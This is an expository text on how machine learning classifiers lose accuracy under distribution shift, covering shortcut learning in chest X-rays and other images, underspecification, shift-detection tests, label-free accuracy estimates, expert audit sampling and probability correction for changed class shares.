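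Another task in WILDS keeps the classes the same and changes only the writers. A small language model predicted a customer's star rating, from one to five, from the text of a product review. On reviews by people who did not appear in the training set, it was right 71.9% of the time. But for the tenth of reviewers on whom it did worst, accuracy was 53.8% or less. Customers, not experts, assigned the stars, so some of these errors may come from people who use the scale in an unusual way. An examiner who uses a language model to grade essays faces the same difficulty. The model can agree well with the examiner on average on last year's essays and still do a poor job of grading students who write differently from most others, and the next school may have more of those students.

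## Why networks fail where the expert's method still works

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on the training examples, and any feature that predicts the label helps reduce them. A radiologist recognises pneumonia by cloudy areas in the lungs. But if most of the training patients with pneumonia were too ill to leave their beds, their X-rays came from portable machines, and the look of a portable X-ray also predicts pneumonia. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training setting but is not what the expert judges by. An internal test cannot expose a shortcut, because the test items come from the same setting, where the shortcut still works.

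### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They fine-tuned a network pretrained on everyday photographs, using X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai, or both. They never split a patient's images from these two hospitals between the training and test sets, so the test patients were new to the network.

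| Training data | AUC, internal test | AUC at the other training hospital | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | | 0.815 |

The external score was significantly lower in three of the five comparisons. The two exceptions were the Indiana tests of the networks each trained at a single hospital. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so those AUCs are uncertain by about 0.08 either way, and the study could have missed a moderate loss.

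The network in the last row scored 0.931 only when the test mixed X-rays from both hospitals. When the researchers tested it on each hospital separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the networks trained at one hospital, so the additional training data doesn't seem to explain the higher score. Pneumonia was recorded for 34.2% of the X-rays at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH, and a program that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861.

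To use this difference, a network has to recognise where an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained another network to do only that, and it misidentified 14 of 30,450 test X-rays from the two hospitals. Some of the evidence came from the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right. But covering the markers would not have hidden which hospital an X-ray came from. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

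A network built for one hospital can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether portable X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department in all 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed, which the researchers discovered only when they looked through the images afterwards.

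### How a hospital becomes evidence of disease

An invented example with similar disease rates shows where the extra accuracy comes from:

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| Hospital B | 10 | 720 | 1.4% |

Suppose a program gives every patient at A a higher score than every patient at B. If we draw one patient with pneumonia and one without at random, the chance that the first is from A and the second from B is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the program ranks them correctly. The chance that both are from the same hospital is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. Their scores then tie, and a tie counts half. The AUC is therefore 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85, although the program uses no information about the patients' lungs.

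The hospital also changes how likely pneumonia is when an image is ambiguous. If a faint shadow is three times as common with pneumonia as without it, a patient with that shadow has a 60% chance of pneumonia at A and a 4% chance at B. Both figures are correct, so a network that ignored the hospital would make more errors on the combined test set.

When all the patients come from a third hospital, C, the hospital cannot help to rank one patient above another, so the gain disappears. The result can be even worse if some of C's machines resemble those at A and others those at B, because a healthy patient on an A-like machine may rank above a sick one on a B-like machine.

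Zech and colleagues tested this mechanism directly. They put together five sets of 20,000 patients, with half from each hospital and pneumonia in 5% overall. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, internal test | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
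| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal score rose as the hospitals' pneumonia rates moved further apart, whichever hospital had the higher rate. The scores in Indiana did not rise and even fell, but with 39 positive cases the intervals overlap, so the fall is less certain than the absence of a gain. This is the study's best evidence, because the Indiana images and labels were the same for all five networks, so their quality cannot explain the pattern. Choosing the network with the highest internal score would have meant choosing the one with the lowest score in Indiana.

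### Ink, seeds and backgrounds

Some shortcuts are traces of an expert's earlier decision. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a network for skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. Zech and colleagues mention a similar risk with collapsed lungs. Doctors treat them with a chest tube, which is much easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. A network that detects tubes could miss patients in an emergency department who have not been treated yet and still need the diagnosis. An external test might not reveal this, because other hospitals use chest tubes too, but measuring sensitivity separately in patients without a tube would.

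Park and Jung (2026), in *CNN-Based Classification of Ziziphus Seeds with Focal Loss*, trained networks to distinguish a seed used in Korean herbal medicine from a counterfeit. Experts use the surface pattern and the ridges, but the counterfeit seeds are also larger on average, so a network could rely on size instead. One network classified 98.3% of the seeds correctly in the internal test and 82.1% of new seeds photographed with another device. To test whether size was a shortcut, the researchers made all the seeds in the images the same size. Accuracy on the new seeds rose to 84.2% when they enlarged the small seeds and to 88.9% when they shrank the large ones.

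Size therefore seems to explain some of the 16-point loss, but probably less than half. Randomly varying the seeds' size during training, which should also make size less useful, left the accuracy on new seeds at 82.1%. The camera, the lighting, and the seeds' origin and harvest had changed too.

Networks learn shortcuts from wildlife camera pictures because each camera photographs the same background thousands of times. If a camera stands at a waterhole visited mostly by zebras, a network can use the waterhole to predict zebras. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) noted that none of the earlier studies it reviewed had reported results for new locations. *A deep active learning system for species identification and counting* (2019) explains that each label applies to the whole picture, so the training data do not show which part contains the animal. Empty pictures are a simple test because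 they contain only background. According to *An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection* (2020), networks trained on Serengeti photographs classified nearly all the empty pictures from another project as containing animals.

Masking the background is a more direct test. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024) compares classifiers trained on full pictures, on pictures cropped to the animal, and on cropped pictures with the remaining background removed. Both changes made the classifiers less dependent on familiar locations. But with cropped pictures, performance was still about 15% lower at new locations, so the background was only part of the problem. Masking leaves differences in light and viewing angle. A project can also paste an animal from one camera's picture onto another camera's background. If the network's answer changes, the network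 is relying on the background.

### Equal scores, different networks

Sometimes the expert's feature and a shortcut predict the training labels equally well. Suppose a network computes w₁ × (cloudy lung) + w₂ × (portable machine), and the two features always occur together in the training data. Weights of 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 0 and 1 then give the same answers, and no test on similar data can distinguish them. At a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone, the first pair still works, but the last is useless because it gives every patient the same score. The random starting weights and the order of the training examples can determine which solution a network learns.

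D'Amour and colleagues use the term underspecification for this problem, in which one training procedure can produce many networks that have equally good internal scores but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of an image network that differed only in their random numbers. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs poorly predicted its score on the altered ones.

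The same team trained ten copies of a network for diabetic retinopathy and tested them on photographs from a type of camera not used in training. The AUC varied significantly more between copies on these photographs than on the standard test set. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types used in training but clearly different calibration on the new one. Copies of a network that classified skin conditions also varied in accuracy on some skin types, but most of that variation could have been chance.

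Underspecification and the ink marks are different problems. The ink may carry information that the rest of the image lacks, in which case every copy with the best possible internal score has to use it and fails when it is gone. With underspecification, only some copies lose accuracy in the new setting.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned six copies of a pretrained speech model for transcription on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. All six started with identical weights, so they differed mainly in the order of the training examples and in which units were temporarily switched off during training. On new audiobook recordings, their error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On recordings by volunteers, they were up to 8.57 points apart, and the copy with the best internal score did worst. A difference this large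 may not occur in classification, because transcription errors can accumulate in ways they cannot when a network chooses one class.

An external test therefore applies only to the copy that was tested. If a company retrains its network, the old external result may no longer hold, even if the training data and internal score are the same. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that variation between copies also raises the evidence needed to claim that one medical imaging model is better than another.

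### Large pretrained networks

Pretraining reduces these problems but does not remove them. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their photograph experiment with 30 copies of a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images. Its accuracy on pixelated photographs was 55.5%, compared with 19.7% for the smaller network. The standard deviation between copies fell to 0.8 points, which was still about nine times the figure for ordinary photographs. Ginjala and colleagues repeated their test with three copies of a model four times as large. The copies differed by 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 points on the volunteers' recordings.

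Park and Jung also fine-tuned a pretrained network on their seeds. It lost 16 points on the new seeds, as much as the network they had trained from random weights. This would be expected if the shortcut is in the project's own labelled examples. Pretrained features describe a seed's size as well as its surface, and both help predict the labels used for fine-tuning. Similarly, any classifier that uses the features of the pathology network, which grouped images by medical centre, could use the centre as a shortcut.

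The models in these experiments are small by current standards. A much larger model that is given the experts' written rules and no labelled examples cannot learn shortcuts from the project's training set. It may still have learned shortcuts from its pretraining data, and only a test with masked or altered items can show whether it uses them.

### Other reasons for a lower score

A drop in accuracy does not prove that a network used a shortcut. The new items may be harder to classify, their images may be poorer, their labels may be less reliable, or the classes may occur in different proportions.

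Labels can be wrong so often that a network could lose many points for correct answers. The two radiologists who checked labels for Rafferty and Rajan each looked at 120 X-rays per collection, 20 for each of six labels, and agreed with only 49% to 59% of the labels in a collection. For pneumonia, they agreed with between 15% and 45%. These figures do not apply to the full collections, where "no finding", a more reliable label, is much more common.

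Faulty labels cannot explain all the losses that Rafferty and Rajan measured between collections. One type of network had an average AUC of 0.85 on the Stanford collection when they trained it on that collection, but only 0.50 when they trained it on the Boston one. The test labels were the same in both cases, and the same program had produced the labels for both collections. Shortcuts may be responsible, since another network could tell almost perfectly which collection an X-ray came from. But 0.50 is no better than guessing and far below what Zech's team found between hospitals, so a difference in how the collections' images were processed probably contributed.

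A project can separate these explanations by having experts relabel a random sample of items from both settings:

1. Mix the items from the two settings, and hide the old labels and the network's answers.
2. Have a panel assign new labels under one written definition and note which images are too poor to judge.
3. Have another expert, who is not on the panel, classify the same items alone.
4. Score the network and this expert against the panel's labels, and weight the classes so that both settings have the same mix.

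Here is an invented result:

| Comparison | Training setting | New setting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, old labels | 92% | 76% | 16 points |
| Network, panel's labels | 92% | 81% | 11 points |
| Network, panel's labels, same class mix | 92% | 83% | 9 points |
| Single expert, panel's labels, same class mix | 95% | 91% | 4 points |

Wrong or differently defined labels account for 5 of the 16 points, and class shares for 2. The expert also did 4 points worse in the new setting, which suggests that the items are harder or the images poorer. Repeating the comparison on clear images only would help to tell which. The expert did not lose the remaining 5 points, and a shortcut is a plausible cause of that loss. Masking the suspected feature, or comparing patients who differ in it but are otherwise similar, can test this.

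The division is approximate, because images that are hard for people are not always hard for networks. It also requires many labels. With 200 items from each setting, each percentage is uncertain by 3 to 5 points. That is precise enough to explain a drop of 30 points, but not to show that the last 5 points in this example are real.

### How people cope with unfamiliar material

Changes in the material affect experts too. In the 1995 galaxy study, the astronomers' classifications differed from each other by 1.8 types and from a catalogue based on other plates by 2.2, though some of the increase may come from the people who made the catalogue rather than the plates.

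It is harder to say whether people are less affected than networks. In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) used an image generator to make test pictures that were increasingly different from the training pictures. The accuracy of many common networks dropped sharply, even where the researchers could hardly see a difference. Doubling the number of training pictures barely helped. But the comparison with people seems to rest on how the pictures looked to the researchers. Confirming it would require measuring how accurately people classify the same pictures.

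The clearer advantage of experts is that they can refuse to answer, as two of the astronomers did with many of the poor images. The radiologists who checked the X-ray labels sometimes said they could not make out the disease. An ordinary classifier must assign one of its classes to every input, even an X-ray of a knee. The retinopathy system in Punjab likewise accepted nearly all the eyes that people found ungradable.

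Experts can only decline to classify material that looks wrong to them. A radiologist would notice an X-ray with black and white reversed, but probably not the slight differences in image processing that let a network identify which hospital the X-ray came from. Those differences are unlikely to affect the radiologist's diagnosis, but a network may have learned to depend on them.

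## Noticing a shift and estimating accuracy in the new setting

An ordinary network labels whatever it receives, so its operators have to check separately whether the data have changed and whether accuracy has fallen. They can detect many changes in the data using only unlabelled items. Accuracy depends on the correct labels, so estimating it without new expert labels requires an assumption about the kind of shift.

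### Testing whether the data have changed

A two-sample test compares items from the training setting with items from the new one. It gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same distribution. When each item is represented by a single number, the usual test is Kolmogorov–Smirnov. It compares the share of items at or below each value z in the two samples, and its statistic is the largest difference between those shares.

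Suppose the network gives an output of 0.9 or less to 30% of the echoes at an old radar and 45% of those at a new one, and no other cutoff gives a larger gap. The statistic is then 0.15. With *n* items in each sample, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). That threshold is 0.19 for 100 items and 0.06 for 1,000, so a gap of 0.15 would be significant with 1,000 items per sample but not with 100.

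Because an image consists of thousands of numbers, a team has to decide whether to test the inputs themselves, a shorter list of features computed from them, or the network's output probabilities. With K numbers per item, the team can run K separate tests and apply the Bonferroni correction, raising an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/K. It can also use the maximum mean discrepancy test, which checks whether items resemble others from their own sample more than they resemble items from the other sample. A third option is to train a classifier to tell the two settings apart, as for the distance in the target-error bound, and test whether it does better than guessing on new items.

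Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these options on handwritten digits and small photographs. They altered the test images in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating the pictures or removing part of one class. The table shows how often separate tests on each number or the classifier detected the change.

| What the test compared | 100 new items | 1,000 | 10,000 |
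|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| 32 features summarising the pixels | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| The network's class probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Only the class the network chose | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| A classifier trained to tell the settings apart | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The class probabilities worked best, and every project already has them. Keeping only the chosen class discards much of the information. Small changes were hard to detect with any method. When the researchers removed some items of one class, the test on class probabilities detected the change in 7% of trials with 100 items and 70% with 10,000.

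For data that arrive continuously, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv propose a check that needs less computation in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022). They set confidence thresholds on data from the training setting and calculate the lowest share of items that should still exceed each one if nothing has changed. If the share in the latest batch falls below that limit, the program raises an alarm. A project that defers uncertain items to experts can do something similar, without labels, by tracking how many it defers. In the skin-lesion study, the share of images the network accepted fell from 35% to 7% on smartphone pictures.

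### Harmless alarms and missed changes

A statistically significant difference does not always affect accuracy. Rabanser's team trained a network on photographs of 100 objects taken from angles between 0° and 175°, then tested it on photographs of the same objects taken from 180° to 355°. The statistical tests clearly detected the change, but the network was as accurate as before. The tests also detected a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which are supposed to come from the same source. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, but this did not reduce accuracy either.

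Such alarms become more common as the samples grow. With 100,000 items in each sample, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is significant for a gap of less than one percentage point. A busy project should therefore also set a minimum gap, based on how much its outputs varied when audits found no loss of accuracy.

Missing a harmful shift is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. All these tests compare only p(x), or something computed from it, so they cannot detect a concept shift that leaves p(x) unchanged, such as a change in how a disease is defined.

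Rabanser and colleagues suggest judging whether a detected change is harmful by labelling the items that look most typical of the new setting and checking the network's answers on them. This is a quick way to find problems, but the items are not a random sample. If only a tenth of the new data have changed, the error rate among these items will overstate the overall loss of accuracy.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

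The simplest estimate of accuracy without labels is average confidence:

1. Run the network on unlabelled items from the new setting.
2. Record the highest class probability for each item.
3. Use the average of these probabilities as the estimated accuracy.

Estimating a network's accuracy from its average confidence assumes that the network is calibrated in the new setting. If it is 95% confident on average but right only 70% of the time, the estimated accuracy is 95%.

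Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced average thresholded confidence, which relies less on the exact probabilities:

1. Measure the network's accuracy on labelled validation items from the training setting.
2. Find the threshold for which the share of validation items with higher confidence equals that accuracy.
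3. Use the share of new items above the same threshold as the estimated accuracy.

For example, suppose a network is right on 90% of its validation items, and 90% of all validation items have a confidence above 0.70. If only 80% of items in the new setting are above that threshold, the method estimates the network's accuracy there as 80%. The method assumes that the number of items below the threshold is still about equal to the number of errors in the new setting, though they need not be the same items. It fails if the network makes its new errors with high confidence, as it might when it relies on a shortcut.

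### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Another estimate uses two networks trained on the same examples from different random starting weights. The share of new items on which they disagree is the estimated error.

The two-class case shows why this can work. Suppose that for each item in a group, a share *q* of all networks trained this way would call it positive, and that the same share *q* of the items really is positive. A randomly chosen network is then wrong with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q). Two randomly chosen networks disagree with the same probability. If *q* is 0.9, both probabilities are 18%.

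This method also assumes a form of calibration, but of the networks as a group. The assumption fails if the networks make the same mistakes. If all of them have learned to recognise portable X-ray machines instead of pneumonia, they can agree almost perfectly and still be wrong.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to use agreement that does not require calibration. It builds on an observation by Miller and colleagues in 2021. If someone plots the external accuracy of many classifiers against their internal accuracy, the points often lie close to a straight line. Both accuracies first go through the probit function, which turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The relation is then

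probit(external accuracy) = a × probit(internal accuracy) + b

For a well-known set of everyday photographs and a later set collected to reproduce it, *a* is 0.842 and *b* is −0.216. A network with an internal accuracy of 95% has a probit of 1.645, so the line gives an external probit of 0.842 × 1.645 − 0.216 = 1.17, which corresponds to an accuracy of 88%.

Fitting this line takes labels from the new setting. Baek's team discovered that agreement between pairs of neural networks follows nearly the same line, and measuring agreement takes no labels. For the same photographs, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205, which gives an estimate of 89% for the same network. The procedure is:

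1. Train several networks on the same data, or collect existing ones.
2. For every pair, measure how often they agree on internal test items and on unlabelled new items.
3. Apply the probit function to these shares and fit a line.
4. If the points lie close to the line, use it to convert each network's internal accuracy into an estimated external accuracy.

The relation between internal accuracy and accuracy in the new setting is weaker in some of the fields where experts do the sorting. R², the share of the variation that a line explains, was above 0.97 for everyday photographs, even with artificial fog or snow, and 0.998 for satellite images. It was 0.74 for pictures from wildlife cameras and 0.26 for images of tissue from different hospitals. Networks with the same internal accuracy on the tissue images differed widely in accuracy at the new hospital, a pattern D'Amour and colleagues call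 underspecification.

In both cases the points for agreement between networks also fell far from a line, so a project team could have seen without labels that the method was unreliable. A new definition of disease, however, does not change the agreement between networks, so the points can lie on a perfect line while the estimate is badly wrong.

### How far off the estimates are

The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy in Garg and colleagues' experiments. They first adjusted the networks' probabilities using data from the training setting. The agreement column is for the simple method with two networks.

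| New data | Average confidence | Agreement of two networks | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, collected again or drawn by artists | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images from other years and regions | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Product reviews by other customers | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things of kinds missing from the training set | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

Thresholded confidence did best throughout, but its error was still 11 points when familiar classes contained unfamiliar kinds of living things. A wildlife project that moves to a new region could face this situation. Baek and colleagues report an average error of at most 2 points for their own method where agreement followed a line.

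Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, estimate a network's accuracy by comparing its answers with a combination of its own predictions and those of a large pretrained model. Across 18 sets of test images, their estimates were off by an average of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for the best earlier method. With an error of that size, a network estimated to be 90% accurate could easily be only 84% accurate.

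*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger reason for caution. The team trained eight networks to distinguish targets from the radar echoes of sea waves. They trained each network on one set of recordings and tested it on 70 others, made at different times and in different sea states. Average confidence was off by a mean of 32 points and thresholded confidence by 27. These means give recordings with high error rates as much weight as the rest, so they are not directly comparable with the figures above. But both methods failed mostly when the network was performing badly, which is when its operators most needed an accurate estimate.

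Zang's team reduced the error to between 2 and 4 points by comparing the network's output probabilities with the class shares in the training data. This replaces one assumption with another, that the class shares stay the same in the new data. If the true share of targets rose from 10% to 30% and the network identified every one with complete confidence, the method would estimate an error of 20%, although the network made no mistakes. The researchers also acknowledge that the method can miss errors that leave the class shares unchanged, such as when the network mistakes two classes for each other equally often.

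### The same photographs with different accuracies

No method of this kind can work for every shift. To see why, suppose an eye clinic has 1,000 labelled photographs and a network that calls a patient diseased whenever it finds a certain mark.

| Training setting | Mark | No mark |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 450 | 50 |
| Healthy | 150 | 350 |

The network is right on 450 + 350 = 800 photographs, or 80%. At a second clinic, 360 of 1,000 unlabelled photographs show the mark, compared with 600 at the first. The accuracy there depends on what has changed:

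- In a covariate shift, a mark means disease as often as before, in 75% of cases, and its absence means health in 87.5%. The network is right on 0.75 × 360 + 0.875 × 640 = 830 photographs, or 83%.
- In a label shift, 90% of diseased and 30% of healthy eyes still have the mark. Only 100 patients can then be diseased, because 0.9 × 100 + 0.3 × 900 = 360. The network is right on 90 + 630 = 720 photographs, or 72%.
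- If the second clinic uses another definition of disease, the accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

The unlabelled photographs are identical in all three cases, so any method that uses only these photographs and the first clinic's data must give the same estimate each time, and that estimate cannot be right in all three. Garg's team prove more generally that, without restrictions on the classifier, its accuracy in the new setting can be determined only if the assumptions about the shift also determine the correct labelling rule there.

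Experts could largely tell the two shifts apart by labelling a few photographs. If they labelled 30 photographs that have the mark, they would find about 22 diseased eyes after the covariate shift and about 8 after the label shift.

### How many labels reliable prediction sets need

Researchers sometimes want an uncertainty estimate for each item. A prediction set provides one by listing all the classes that remain plausible, such as "mild or moderate", and it includes the correct class at a chosen rate, such as 90%. That rate is an average, so it can be much lower for some classes. In one experiment with 60 types of human movement, the sets contained the correct class 88% of the time overall but only 70% of the time for the worst class.

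That experiment comes from Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. They prove that even with unlimited labels from the training setting and unlimited unlabelled items from the new one, a program cannot, in general, produce sets that are both reliable for every class and as small as possible. Always listing every class would be reliable but useless. The number of labels needed per class from the new setting grows in proportion to (log K)/ε², where K is the number of classes and ε is the acceptable error in each class's threshold. Halving ε therefore takes four times as many labels.

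The program also needs a minimum number of labels per class, because it must find a score that at least 90% of the class's items stay below. If it has *m* labelled items of that class, there is a 0.9^m chance that all their scores fall below the required level, leaving no observed score high enough. To be 95% sure about all 60 classes at once, Han and colleagues require 0.9^m to be at most 0.05/120, which takes 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total. With two classes, the same formula gives 42 labels per class. If a class makes up 1% of the items, finding 74 examples of it would take about 7,400 random labels.

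### The audit sample

Estimating overall accuracy takes far fewer labels. Experts label a random set of items from the target setting, called an audit sample, and the share of the network's answers that match their labels estimates its accuracy. This works whether the inputs, the class shares or the definition has changed, as long as the experts apply the current definition.

For an expected accuracy *p* and a 95% margin *m*, the number of labels is

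n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²

With p = 0.90 and m = 0.03, this is 3.84 × 0.09/0.0009, or about 385 labels.

| Margin around an accuracy of 90% | 5 points | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | 139 | 385 | 865 | 3,458 |

The number of labels needed hardly depends on how many items the network classifies, so 385 labels, spread over the day, would be enough for the 432,000 daily echoes from the Goose Bay radar. If the accuracy is 80%, the margin of error widens only to 4 percentage points.

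Garg's team call new labels from the target setting "prohibitively expensive", especially if the data keep changing. That may be true for sea radar, where somebody has to find out afterwards what was in the water. But a grader who needs a minute per photograph can label 385 in about six and a half hours, and few clinics would consider that too much work before relying on a network.

Audit labels can also show where the errors are. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, use part of an audit sample to train a small second model that predicts whether the old network is right about an item. They use the rest to set the size of the prediction sets. Labels used to train the second model cannot also be used to test it, so a project that does both needs a larger sample.

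### Auditing rare classes

Suppose a network classifies 100,000 photographs, 2,000 of them as positive. A random sample of 385 photographs would include only about eight of those 2,000, too few to estimate what fraction of the positive classifications are correct. Getting 100 of them by random sampling would require labeling about 5,000 photographs.

Stratifying by predicted class requires far fewer expert labels, because the network has already sorted the photographs. Experts could label a random sample of 100 from the 2,000 it classified as positive and 285 from the 98,000 it classified as negative. Suppose they confirm 80 of the 100 positives and find three missed cases among the 285 negatives.

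1. The share of positive answers that are correct is 80%, with a margin of about 8 points.
2. The overall accuracy is 0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × (282/285) = 98.6%. Without the weights, the result would be 362/385 = 94%, which is too low because the sample contains too many predicted positives.
3. The network found about 1,600 true cases and missed about 98,000 × 3/285 = 1,030, so its sensitivity is about 61%.

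The sensitivity estimate is very rough because it depends on three missed cases. The true share of missed cases among the negatives could be from 0.4% to 3.0%, which would put the sensitivity between about 35% and 82%. Experts can narrow this range by dividing the negatives further by the network's output and labelling more of those just below the threshold, where most of the missed cases probably are. They should still label some of the confident negatives, or they will never find a class of cases that the network misses completely.

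### One external test or repeated local ones

In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that hospitals should stop treating an external test as proof that a model is safe, because such a test covers one population, in certain hospitals, during one period. Their example is Epic's commercial model for warning of sepsis. Epic reported an AUC of 0.73 to 0.83 from three health systems, but later studies found 0.60 to 0.64. Youssef and colleagues recommend recurring local validation, in which each hospital tests the model before using it and repeats the test regularly. The model can first run in "silent mode", in which staff record its output and compare it with what happened, but do not act on the output.

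The evidence from retinal screening and radiology supports testing networks locally, since nobody could predict which ones would lose accuracy. Local tests take expert time, which Youssef and colleagues do not discuss. A patient's records eventually show whether they had sepsis, but an expert usually has to label an image. Four audits a year, each of 385 photographs, require 1,540 labels. For a clinic with 20,000 patients a year and one label per patient, that is less than 8% of the work the network took over. A clinic with 1,000 patients a year would spend more time on audits than on grading every patient without the network. It could accept a wider margin of error, audit once a year, or pool its results with similar clinics, although pooling can hide a problem at one of them.

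Youssef's team also suggest that external tests may be unnecessary, but that seems to go too far. A hospital has to choose a product before it can test one locally, and a poor external result can save hundreds of hospitals from running their own audits.

### A monitoring schedule

A clinic that uses a network to grade retinal photographs might monitor it like this:

| When | What to do | Who does it |
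|---|---|---|
| Before anyone relies on the network | Run it silently and audit 385 photographs | Graders who do not see its answers |
| Every week | Log the camera, the software and network versions, the share of each predicted class, the average confidence and the share deferred, and test the outputs for a shift | A technician |
| Every three months | Audit 385 photographs, with extra ones from rare predicted classes | Graders |
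| After a new camera, definition, software version or group of patients | Run an extra audit | Graders, at the technician's request |
| Once a year | Mix 50 old photographs into an audit and compare the new labels with the old ones | A senior grader |

The yearly comparison checks whether the graders' own standards have moved, which none of the tests on inputs or outputs can detect.

Repeated testing produces false alarms. If nothing changes and the weekly tests are independent, testing at the 5% level gives a 1 − 0.95^52 = 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The Bonferroni correction would lower the level to 0.05/52, or about 0.001, but the test would then miss more real changes. As a compromise, the clinic can react only when two weeks in a row are significant, which limits the chance of a false alarm to about 13% a year. The tests also assume independent items, so the clinic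 should use only one photograph per patient. Rabanser's team left open how to test a stream in which successive items resemble each other.

The clinic should also decide in advance which audit results count as an alarm. Suppose the network's accuracy is normally 90% and the clinic treats any result below 87% as an alarm. With 385 labels per audit, a network that is still 90% accurate triggers a false alarm in about one audit in 40. If accuracy has fallen to 85%, a single audit has about an 86% chance of detecting the drop.

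An alarm from the weekly test should lead to an audit, because the change may be harmless. An alarm from an audit should go to a named person with the authority to stop using the network that day, preferably a senior grader rather than the technician or the company that sold the network. That person can look at the misclassified photographs with the technician, check the log for a new camera or software version, and send the work back to the graders until the cause is found.

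## Restoring accuracy after a shift, and when to return the work to experts

When an audit shows that accuracy has dropped, the right repair depends on what changed. It may require no new expert labels, or as many as the original training did.

| What has changed | Repair | New expert labels for the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The instrument or the image processing | Restore the old processing or standardise the input | None |
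| The share of each class | Correct the output probabilities | None |
| The level of the outputs, though items still rank well | Set new thresholds | Dozens to a few hundred |
| The mix or appearance of the items | Train on more sites, adapt the network or fine-tune it | None to thousands |
| The definition of a class | Relabel and retrain | Hundreds or more |

Every repair also needs a fresh audit sample, because labels that guided the repair cannot test it.

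### Correcting probabilities for new class shares

A network's output reflects both the evidence in the item and how common each class was in the training set. In a label shift only the class shares change, so a project can replace the old shares with the new ones and leave the network alone. It multiplies each class probability by that class's new share divided by its old share, then divides the results by their sum so that they add up to 1:

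corrected P(i) = P(i) × new(i)/old(i) ÷ Σ [P(j) × new(j)/old(j)]

The Goose Bay network learned from an almost even mix of good and bad echoes. Suppose it gives an echo a 40% chance of being good at a radar where 82% of echoes are good. Multiplying each class's probability by its share at this radar and dividing by its share in training gives 0.4 × 0.82/0.5 = 0.656 for "good" and 0.6 × 0.18/0.5 = 0.216 for "bad". Dividing the first by their sum gives a corrected chance of 0.656/0.872 = 75%, so the network should accept an echo it would otherwise have rejected. At a radar where only 10% of echoes are good, an output of 80% would fall to 31%.

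With two classes, the correction never changes the order of the items, so it leaves the AUC unchanged and has the same effect as moving the threshold. At the radar with 10% good echoes, the network's output would have to exceed 0.9 before "good" became the more likely answer.

The correction does not remove errors in the original probabilities. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that an error in the log-odds stays the same size, but the error in the probability can grow or shrink. If the 80% in the last example should have been 90%, the corrected value should have been 50% instead of 31%, so an error of 10 percentage points has grown to 19.

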